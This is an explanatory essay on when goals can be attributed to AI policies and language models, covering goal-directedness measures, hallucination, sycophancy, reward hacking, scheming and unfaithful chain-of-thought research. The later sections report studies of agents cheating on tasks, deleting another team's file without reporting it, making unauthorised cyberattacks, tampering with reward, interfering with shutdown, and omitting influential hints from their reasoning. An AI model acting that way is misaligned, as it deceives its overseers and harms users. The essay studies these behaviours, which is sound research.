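An agent that likes coins and is perfectly rational behaves the same as one that dislikes coins and is perfectly irrational, since the second always does what it likes least. If we move the coin to the left, both go left. The goals "get the coin" and "move right" predict different behaviour in that level, but these two descriptions predict the same behaviour in every possible level, so no behavioural experiment can tell them apart.

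We can't decide between liking coins and disliking them by choosing the simpler description. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and changing both signs adds almost nothing to that length.

Preferring simpler descriptions may even favour absurd ones. One is that the agent has no preferences and just acts as it does. Another is that it wants, at every moment, to do exactly what it is doing. Each of these takes little more than a program for the policy itself, and no description of the policy can be much shorter than that. A sensible account of a person is probably longer, because it also has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. For example, people will pay more or less for goods after thinking about an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of their social security number,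 and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible account is longer but don't prove it.

Both signs predict the same behaviour, but the choice between them matters a great deal to anyone who wants to help the agent, because giving it coins is kind only if it likes them. Armstrong and Mindermann were worried about AI systems that learn what people want by watching them. They conclude that such systems need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about one another's wishes and mistakes.

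The proof assumes complete knowledge of the policy but no knowledge of its inner workings or history. These can provide further evidence about a trained policy's goal, though we would still need to decide what makes an inner state a goal.

### Ten moves to the right

Several researchers have tried to say when a goal explains behaviour better than a simple rule does. The basic method is to compare how probable the behaviour is under each explanation.

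Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy can move left or right, and we see it move right ten times towards a coin. If it is heading for the coin and occasionally slips, each of these moves has a probability of 0.9. If it moves at random, each has a probability of 0.5. The evidence favours the goal by

0.9^10 / 0.5^10 = 1.8^10 ≈ 357 to 1

If we thought the two explanations equally likely beforehand, we should now be more than 99.7% sure of the goal. But a third explanation is that the policy always goes right, apart from the same occasional slips. This also gives each move a probability of 0.9, so the likelihood ratio between it and the goal is 1 to 1. The goal seemed well supported only because we had compared it with an explanation that predicted the moves poorly. Another thousand moves towards the same coin wouldn't distinguish the goal from a tendency to go right.

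With the coin on the left, a policy heading for the coin has a probability of only 0.1 of moving right, compared with 0.9 for the device. Each move therefore gives odds of 9 to 1, in favour of the device if the move is to the right and the goal if it is to the left. Three moves in the same direction make the odds 729 to 1, so they provide more evidence than the first ten did.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, applied this method to a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. Their agents head for one of the balloons and sometimes make a wrong move. Their devices respond only to what is directly in front of them and to their own last move, which still allows about 280 trillion different sets of rules. These are some of the results:

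| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 250 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Made 100 random moves | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The roundabout route is better evidence of a goal than the direct one because it is longer and harder to produce with simple rules. The random moves show a weakness of the method, because the calculation has to score one explanation higher even though neither fits them well.

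Langosco and colleagues used the same method to define goal misgeneralisation, and tested the definition on paths they had constructed in a grid. They calculated a 99.99% probability that paths to where the target used to be were the work of an agent. The probability was 7% for paths that wandered mostly at random, like those of a policy that had lost its skills. So the method can distinguish a wrong goal from no goal, at least on paths designed to be clear examples.

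### Would the system adapt?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that Orseau and colleagues consider only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is ideal for stopping the water, but it isn't trying to, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues propose that agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

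For example, suppose a mouse is on an icy path with a square on each side. It moves the way it intends 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 70%, so right is the better choice. Now suppose the ice gets slipperier and the mouse goes the wrong way 75% of the time. Trying to go right then succeeds only 30% of the time. A mouse that discovers this and starts trying to go left is an agent by this definition, and one that keeps trying to go right is not. Dickinson's instrumental criterion for rats is similar.

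By this standard, most trained policies are not agents, because their weights no longer change. Kenton and colleagues compare them with a thermostat. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn the cooler on whenever the room got cold. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have built a different thermostat. The thermostat and the process that created it do adapt when taken together, and so do a policy and its training.

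This fits the CoinRun results well. Scattering the coins during training produces a policy that goes for coins, whereas a policy trained before the coins are scattered keeps going right. The coin affects what training produces but has little effect on what the finished policy does, as we would expect if the reason for moving right is a free-floating rationale. The definition is stricter than everyday talk of goals, though, because it would exclude a frozen policy that could represent a coin and plan a route to it but couldn't learn that the controls had been reversed.

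### A score for goal-directedness

Instead of sorting systems into agents and devices, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how well a goal predicts what a system does. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It starts from a utility function *U*, which gives each move a value according to its expected result. For a single choice between *n* moves, the predicted probability of a move is

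*p*(move) = e^(*β* × *U*(move)) / (the sum of e^(*β* × *U*) over all *n* moves)

The number *β* sets how reliably the system picks the better moves. At 0 it chooses at random, and at very high values it almost always picks the best. MEG is then

MEG = average of [ln *p*(move) − ln(1/*n*)], using the *β* that makes this average largest

MEG averages over the moves the system actually makes, so it measures how much better the goal predicts those moves than random guessing does. For a series of choices, MEG sums the terms, and *U* must also account for later moves.

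Suppose cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has utility 1 and missing it has utility −1. The best *β* is ln 2, which makes the predicted probability of going towards the cheese 0.8. The average of ln *p* is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Subtracting ln(1/2), which is −0.69, gives a MEG of 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves, and one that moves at random scores 0.

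A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because *β* can be negative. MEG shows that the cheese matters to the mouse's behaviour, but not whether the mouse seeks or avoids it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could add a minus sign for systems that do worse than chance. This would be reasonable, but it would also be a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say we need.

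MEG also depends on where we test the system. A mouse that always goes right scores 0.69 for seeking cheese if the cheese is always on the right, but 0 if the cheese is equally often on each side. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that genuine goals might be those that keep predicting behaviour when conditions change.

They also found that the score for reaching a target fell as the target got bigger, even for policies that always took the best route, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that a system is aiming at it. The score depends on what we suppose the goal is about. Any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the top score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, which is one of Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd descriptions. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring only goals about results, such as getting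 cheese.

### Is the score objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. In one of their examples, a mouse near a black hole ends up in the hole whichever way it goes. They worry that its random movements can't be told apart from an attempt to get there. But if every move has the same result, MEG is 0, which MacDermott and colleagues interpret as a lack of evidence for the goal.

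A more serious problem is how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. We can test some of these differences, for example by swapping the cheese for another food. But we could always add more details to the goal, and no experiment tests them all. Biologists have the same difficulty when deciding whether frogs snap at flies to get food or to get nutrition.

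*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), which describes systems purely by their outward behaviour, similarly notes that in general there are many ways to interpret a system as an agent. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) also argues, without a formal proof, that whether something is an agent depends on the frame of reference we choose.

A MEG score depends on our choices, but it needn't be arbitrary, because two people who choose the same environment, possible results and utility function will calculate the same score. They still have to make those choices themselves, and a high score for one goal doesn't rule out an equally high score for another.

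A low score can mislead too, because a system may have a goal but lack the ability to reach it. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method from Tom Everitt and colleagues that first measures what a system can do, then compares its performance with the best those abilities allow.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined both the behaviour and the internal representations of a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, as it navigated grids to a target square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the target every time. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. These moves could come from a general tendency to collect keys or from a mistake about the layout, and we can't tell which from behaviour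 alone.

The researchers therefore used probes to reconstruct the model's internal map of the grid. The map was rough, but it preserved the approximate positions of the model and the target, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. A move that looks aimless on the real grid may make sense on the model's inaccurate map. To confirm that the map guides the model's moves, researchers would have to alter the map and see whether the moves change, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban agent's plans.

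## Why do language models flatter, guess and cheat?

Few people would look for a motive in the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin, but they are much more likely to look for one in a language model, because it talks. A chatbot that praises a bad business plan seems to want the user to like it, and one that makes up a date seems unwilling to admit ignorance. Training may have rewarded flattery, guessing and cheating on tasks, which would give each behavior a rationale. But a rationale doesn't show that the model represents the reason, and the evidence on that point is much better for cheating than for guessing or flattery.

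### Guessing

For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The paper compares such a model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank.

Suppose an answer has a 20% chance of being right. Giving it earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, so the student should guess. If a wrong answer costs a point, the same guess earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and the student should leave a blank. In general, if *p* is the chance of being right,

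average score for answering = *p* − (1 − *p*) × penalty

| Penalty for a wrong answer | 20% chance of being right | 60% chance | 95% chance | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 50% |
| 3 | −2.20 | −0.60 | 0.80 | 75% |
| 9 | −7.00 | −3.00 | 0.50 | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues want tests to state a confidence threshold *t* and charge *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake, so that answering pays only when *p* is above *t*. (They give a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.)

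Nine of the ten popular tests they examined mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Developers use these tests mainly to compare models, so the marking affects a model only indirectly, when developers adjust its training to raise its scores. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a more direct route through reward models, programs trained to predict which answers human raters would prefer. If a reward model gives higher scores to long, confident answers, training pushes the language model towards making up detailed answers.

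Some wrong answers would appear even if nothing rewarded guessing. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text that contains many birthdays. If a birthday appears only once, the model has little to distinguish the right date from other plausible ones. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. The first invented dates are therefore a by-product of learning to imitate text. The marking is meant to explain why models keep inventing answers after later training, which could have taught them to admit ignorance.

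To represent the reason for guessing, a model would have to encode both that it is unsure and that a guess might earn points when a blank answer can't. There is some evidence that models encode their uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which a model's activations helped to predict whether its answer was correct. But being able to extract this information from the activations doesn't show that the model uses it.

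Researchers could test the second part by telling a model how they will mark its answers and then varying the penalty for mistakes. A model that guesses out of habit should go on answering, while one that takes the score into account should start to say "I don't know" when it is unsure, and should need more confidence to answer as the penalty rises. Even then, the model might just be following the instructions about marking, and might never take marks into account when nobody mentions them.

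### Flattery

Researchers call a model sycophantic if it agrees with people or praises them when it should disagree. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings can favour agreement, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users in a small trial liked it.

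The update also changed other things, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed. If they did produce the flattery, its rationale was free-floating, because nobody seems to have intended to train a model to flatter. OpenAI wanted a more useful model, and users gave a thumbs-up to answers they liked.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how training can turn a slight preference for agreement into a strong habit. In their idealised model, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(*β* × reward), then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. The number *β* sets how hard training pushes towards high rewards.

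Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time before training. Training gives a reward of 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting the user. Afterward, the model agrees 40% of the time if *β* is 1, 65% if it is 2 and 83% if it is 3. If both replies had the same reward, the rate would stay at 20%. A model that never agreed with false claims before training would still never do so afterward, because training multiplies the probabilities the model already has.

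According to Shapira and colleagues, training increases agreement if agreeing replies are over-represented among those that earn high rewards. Agreement can therefore increase as a by-product of selection for something else. Suppose corrections always earn 1, while nine in ten agreeing replies earn 0 and the tenth earns 4 because it is unusually charming. Agreeing replies then earn only 0.4 on average. Gentle training, with *β* at 0.1, reduces agreement slightly, from 20% to 19%. Stronger training, with *β* at 1, raises it from 20% to 37%, because selection for charm favors the few charming replies so heavily.

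Whether human raters prefer agreement depends on who they are and what they are rating. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade the replies in three collections of human ratings. The collections were HH-RLHF, rated by crowdworkers; Chatbot Arena, rated by visitors to a public website; and Community Alignment, rated by annotators from five countries. The last column gives the difference between "more" and "less" when the user had made an invalid claim about morals or relationships.

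| Ratings | Preferred reply agreed more | Preferred reply agreed less | Difference for invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement was weak, and it was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had said something true. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model could still learn from such ratings to agree rather than to be truthful. If most users' claims are true, raters who reward truth will also reward agreement, and training can't separate the two.

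They also retrained a small Llama model with different rewards. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make an automated judge favour flattery, and Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote the marking instructions. For each value, they trained one copy of the Llama model using marking instructions that emphasised the value and another using instructions that emphasised its opposite. After 10 training steps, the first group wrongly agreed with users only 0.3 percentage points more often than the second. After 1,000 steps, the first group did so 39.9% of the time and the second 36.9%, and the difference went the same way for all 20 values.

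This is good evidence that rewards can produce the habit, though the effect was small and the researchers had picked the values to bring it out. The reason wasn't always free-floating. Nobody had asked for flattery, but the marking instructions for "social harmony" favoured replies that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is wrong, which is very close to a written reason for it.

A flattering model might represent whether the user is pleased, or it might only have a rule for agreeing. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that 14 models wrongly agreed 7 percentage points more often, on average, when a description of the user came just before the question. A description of somebody else made little difference. So the models used information about the user, but a rule for echoing views that fit the description would produce the same result.

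A more informative test would separate agreeing with users from pleasing them. Researchers could describe a user who holds a false belief but is always grateful for a correction. A model with a simple habit of agreement should still agree, while one that represents pleasing the user as its reason should correct the mistake. A model that was only trying to be accurate would also correct it, so they would need to include users who dislike corrections too.

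### Cheating

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running programs. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in an average of 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

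We can't tell from these rates why the agents cheated. Faisal gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. The agent may have represented the file as a quick way to a good score, or it may just not have checked who needed it.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in a different kind of test, in which models look for a hidden string of characters by breaking into simulated computer systems. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts as cheating any action that the rules forbid or that falls outside the task, without implying that the model intended to deceive. All five models cheated at least sometimes. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives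 the rate for GPT-5.4 as 14.1%. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less than others, so AISI thinks the details of training matter a good deal.

Training rewards cheating whenever the scoring program can't distinguish a trick from a solution. If a model earns a reward when software passes every test, disabling the difficult tests earns the same reward as fixing the software. Researchers call this reward hacking.

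In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained a large model on 80 sets of tasks that they knew had such loopholes. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised cyberattack in their simulations. Afterwards, it attacked systems without permission to get the answers to a test, and it also tampered with its own reward. This comparison shows that the training changed the model, but confirming that the loopholes were responsible would also require a copy trained for equally long on tasks without them.

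A model seems to learn different things from cheating depending on whether it has permission, even when the reward is the same. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which a model that learned to exploit loopholes also began to misbehave more widely. When the researchers told the model that exploiting loopholes was acceptable, the wider misbehaviour almost disappeared.

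### Does the model represent its grader?

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) points out that a model can cheat without representing reward. For example, it might always disable difficult tests because that habit has been rewarded. The paper calls a model reward-seeking only if it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

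Their test changes that belief and leaves the task alone. They can't rely on telling the model in a prompt what the grader rewards, because it may not believe them. Instead, they give two copies of the model further training on invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, graders reward one way of writing a repeated step in a program and OpenAI's leaders prefer another. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The researchers then give both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculate

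grader gap = how often a copy uses the first style when the grader prefers it − how often a copy uses it when the grader prefers the other

For example, rates of 70% and 20% would give a gap of 50 percentage points. Documents that merely brought a style to mind wouldn't produce a gap, because both copies read about both styles. A model that followed its developer would produce a negative gap.

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The gap tended to grow from early versions to late ones. It stayed near zero when the documents set two other authorities, such as users and developers, against each other. The test also gave sensible results on models whose training the researchers understood. In one comparison, a model that others had trained to exploit loopholes had a gap of 86 points, against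 33 for the unmodified version.

Another experiment used documents about honesty. One copy learned that graders reward finishing the task at all costs, and the other that they reward admitting failure. The researchers then gave the copies a task they could finish only by breaking a promise. The late version's behaviour depended heavily on which documents it had read, while the early version's changed little.

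This test is much like devaluing a rat's food. It doesn't locate the belief inside the network, but it is hard to see how the documents could have this effect unless some inner state encoded the grader's preferences. Those preferences were therefore probably a represented reason for these versions of o3. Alex Turner had argued that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce policies that pursue reward, but here it seems to have moved one toward doing so.

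### Scheming or misunderstanding?

Some researchers go further and suspect models of scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that their developers don't share. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that the ape researchers relied too much on anecdotes and too readily saw human abilities in animals, and that people who study scheming risk the same mistakes.

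AISI reports that it accidentally gave a model an impossible task. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran a program on an outside service to try to reach AISI's systems, which set off a security alert. A single episode can't show whether the model had a goal of its own or a strong habit of trying the next thing when something fails, even though its behaviour looks determined. AISI's counts over many runs are better evidence that the behaviour is common, but no better as evidence of its cause.

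Reports that models resist being shut down raised the same problem. In these experiments, a model sometimes interfered when it learned during a task that a shutdown was coming. The model had been told both to finish its work and to allow the shutdown, so researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether these conflicting instructions, rather than a wish to survive, could explain the interference. The models they tested complied once the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority.

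Clearer instructions also reduce cheating, but they don't eliminate it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. With no rule against cheating, the models cheated in 33.0% of runs. Under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5%, but eight models still sometimes passed by cheating.

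The drop might mean that many models hadn't realised the shortcuts were off limits. But the warning also changed the consequences of cheating, so a model that cared only about passing would also have had a reason to stop. To separate these explanations, researchers could forbid cheating without mentioning a penalty in one set of runs, and announce a penalty in another that the model has reason to think nobody will enforce.

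Those who think models might have real goals can reply that a misunderstanding doesn't rule this out. A model that interferes with a shutdown to finish its work may still be pursuing the goal of finishing. Højmark and colleagues add that good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of good aims, because a model that seeks reward and one that shares its developers' aims can behave identically when graded.

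The evidence from 2026 partly supports both the critics and their opponents. Qi and colleagues' model wrote at length about satisfying the grader as it misbehaved, and it behaved well when there was no clear grader and no misconduct that would be rewarded. This suggests that it had a fairly specific goal. But they found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond the current task. A model can therefore cheat persistently for a score without having the longer-term plans that people usually associate with scheming.

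### Belief, desire and role play

It may be a mistake to say that a model "believes" its grader rewards something or "wants" a high score. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, urges care with such words. He distinguishes the bare language model, which only predicts what text is likely to come next, from the larger system that holds a conversation. Asked which country is south of Rwanda, the bare model predicts "Burundi" as a likely continuation. Shanahan says this doesn't amount to knowing where Burundi is, just as knowing that "little" often follows "Twinkle, twinkle" isn't knowledge about a star.

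Shanahan thinks that even a simple chatbot doesn't properly have beliefs, because it can't check its words against the world. People can still say that it "knows" something, as they say a phone "thinks" they are in the car park. This is the intentional stance, and he considers it harmless as long as everyone remembers that it is shorthand.

van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, reply that a simple training task needn't produce a simple mechanism. In learning to predict words, models also come to represent the structure of sentences and relations between concepts, though nobody trained them to do so directly. They add that we never observe other people's mental states either. We attribute them because this helps us to predict what people will do, so the useful question is when it helps with language models too.

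In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) asks when it is appropriate to use the word "belief", and he thinks it becomes more appropriate as systems do more. He says he did not mean, as many readers thought, that language models are nothing but word predictors and could never have beliefs. In his example, a person asked whether a pot across the room is full of water can go and look, then change their answer, whereas a simple chatbot can't. A system that sees pictures, looks things up, runs programs or controls a robot comes closer to doing this. By this standard, the agents that now search through files and change what they do because of what they find have a better claim to beliefs than the chatbots of 2022.

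Shanahan also mentions a middle way that he and two colleagues proposed in 2023. People can use words such as "wants" more freely if they treat the model as playing a role. On this view, a chatbot that pleads to stay switched on is producing what a certain character would say, and the wish belongs to the character. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* summarises a similar idea from February 2026, that the company's assistant Claude is "something like a character in an AI-generated story".

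Role play plausibly explains what models say about themselves, since they learned from a great deal of fiction. It explains less about what agents do. An agent that deletes another team's file while playing a careless employee has still deleted the file. Role play also doesn't explain why the model plays one character rather than another, which may again depend on what training rewarded.

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine two common arguments that language models have no mental states. One is that if a model can do a task in one form but fails when someone changes it slightly, perhaps it never had the ability. They answer that a model can have an ability and still fail for other reasons. For example, models have miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive words in chunks, not as separate letters. People make odd mistakes too.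 When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many give a number without noticing that the Ark was Noah's.

According to the other argument, once we know how training produced a model's behaviour, we no longer need beliefs or desires to explain it. Grzankowski and colleagues don't think this is decisive either, and the rats that learned to press a lever show why. We couldn't tell from their training alone whether they pressed out of habit or to get the food. In the same way, knowing that training rewarded cheating isn't enough to tell us whether a model now cheats to get reward.

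They think people may provisionally attribute beliefs and desires to language models, as they do to animals, but should be much more cautious about attributing consciousness. On this view, we could say that the late versions of o3 wanted to satisfy their grader, but we need not suppose that they felt anything when they failed.

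## Are the reasons a model gives the ones it acts on?

Unlike a cuckoo chick, which can't say why it pushes eggs out of the nest, a language model will explain almost anything it does if asked. The explanation can sound sensible without describing what produced the behaviour. People often give such explanations too, without meaning to deceive, and psychologists call this confabulation.

### People who explain themselves wrongly

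In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) collected evidence that people often don't know what influenced them. In their best-known example, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason.

In a 1967 experiment by Valins and Ray, people who were afraid of snakes looked at slides while listening to what they thought was their own heartbeat. The sound sped up at slides that warned of an electric shock but stayed steady at slides of snakes. Afterwards, they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds weren't heartbeats. The steady rhythm had apparently made them less afraid, but they didn't report less fear when the researchers asked how frightened they were.

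In another experiment, Bem and McConnell had people write essays against their own opinions. Those who thought they had freely chosen to write the essays moved towards the view they had defended, then said they had held that view a week earlier.

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people who explain their own behaviour may be judging what would plausibly cause such behaviour, much as an observer would, rather than recalling what went on in their minds. Such a judgement is right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, so even a correct explanation needn't come from introspection.

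*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics have confused a mental process with its causes. On this view, the shoppers might have known how they compared the stockings without knowing that position had influenced the result. The objection fairly limits what the stocking study shows, but the shoppers' explanations were still incomplete.

### Carrying the one

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. The researchers traced how the model had produced 95 in this conversation and found the same two pathways as before, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit, so it had not switched to the school method.

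The model's explanation was partly right, because one pathway did use the 6 and the 9. But the explanation misdescribed the steps, so the defence of the shoppers doesn't apply to the model.

Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model acquired its ability to add and its ability to explain addition in different ways. Training strengthened its two pathways for adding because they helped it predict correct sums. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, where people describe carrying. Each ability therefore has its own rationale, and the explanation could score well in training without matching how the model calculated the sum.

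### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

An explanation written after an answer can't have guided it. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that text can affect what they write next, so it has a better chance of containing the reason they act on. To test whether it does, researchers add a hint to a question and, when the hint changes the answer, check whether the reasoning mentions it.

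In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues measured how often models acknowledged hints that had influenced them. Their main result, as reported in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), was that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged these hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Young then tested 12 models with public weights on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and again with hints pointing to a wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted it as influenced by the hint. In those cases, the share of answers in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, but this doesn't show that it had become more open since the earlier study, because Young used more explicit hints and a different method of judging.

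The method of judging makes a large difference. Young had Claude Sonnet 4 decide whether the reasoning relied on the hint. Young also used a method that searched for telltale words, such as "professor", then sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
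| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion has the highest rate by one method and the second lowest by the other. The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but Claude often didn't think their reasoning presented the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. A model's reasoning can therefore mention what influenced the answer without presenting it as an influence.

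The model may also sometimes leave the hint out of its explanation because the hint did not change its answer. A model that is unsure between two answers might switch for some other reason and happen to choose the hinted one. Adding irrelevant text of the same length as the hint to the questions would show how often this happens.

Other results suggest that models fail to mention the hints they use even more often than Young's tests show. All of Young's hints pointed to wrong answers, and Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Chen and colleagues found that when reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. If training rewards only the final answer, it strengthens the use of a hint whether or not the reasoning mentions it. There is then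 a rationale for using hints, but the failure to mention them may be just a by-product of training.

People who read only a model's final answer learn even less. In a rough keyword count, the models Young tested mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress mention of the hint, but a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

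The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' reasoning on ordinary test questions. Suppose a model says yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked whether it is shorter, with a different argument each time. At least one argument is wrong, and a general tendency to say yes might explain both answers better than either argument.

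### Tendencies that nobody described

Models can sometimes describe habits they learned in training, even when the training data never stated those habits. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices, such as preferring a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller certain one. The models then described themselves as risk-seeking, though they had not been trained to describe themselves.

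In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated this with a version of Google's Gemma 2. They also added one fixed set of numbers to the activations of the model without that training. They had chosen the numbers to make the risky choices more likely, but the model also described itself as risk-seeking every time they asked.

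This shows that one change inside the model can produce both the choices and the description. But the change might simply push the model towards the idea of risk, which would make it choose gambles and also answer "risk" when asked whether it preferred risk or safety. Researchers could check this by asking the altered model what a stranger prefers. If it called the stranger risk-seeking too, it would not have been describing itself in particular.

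Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, used a harder task. They invented shoppers, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine, and gave each one random preferences about five features of the product, so one shopper might care a lot about noise and very little about price. They trained the model Qwen3-32B only to make the choices each shopper would make. In separate conversations, they asked it how heavily it weighed each feature.

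The preferences had to be random because a model could otherwise describe itself correctly using common sense alone. A model that chooses quiet machines and says noise matters may only be relying on the fact that most people dislike noise. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that this is why most of their models described their choices better than chance even before training. Nisbett and Wilson had explained people's correct reports in the same way.

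The model learned to choose according to the intended preferences long before it could describe its choices accurately. In a copy saved early in training, the correlation between its choices and the intended preferences was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, but the correlation between its descriptions and its choices was 0.25. In a later copy, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe anything.

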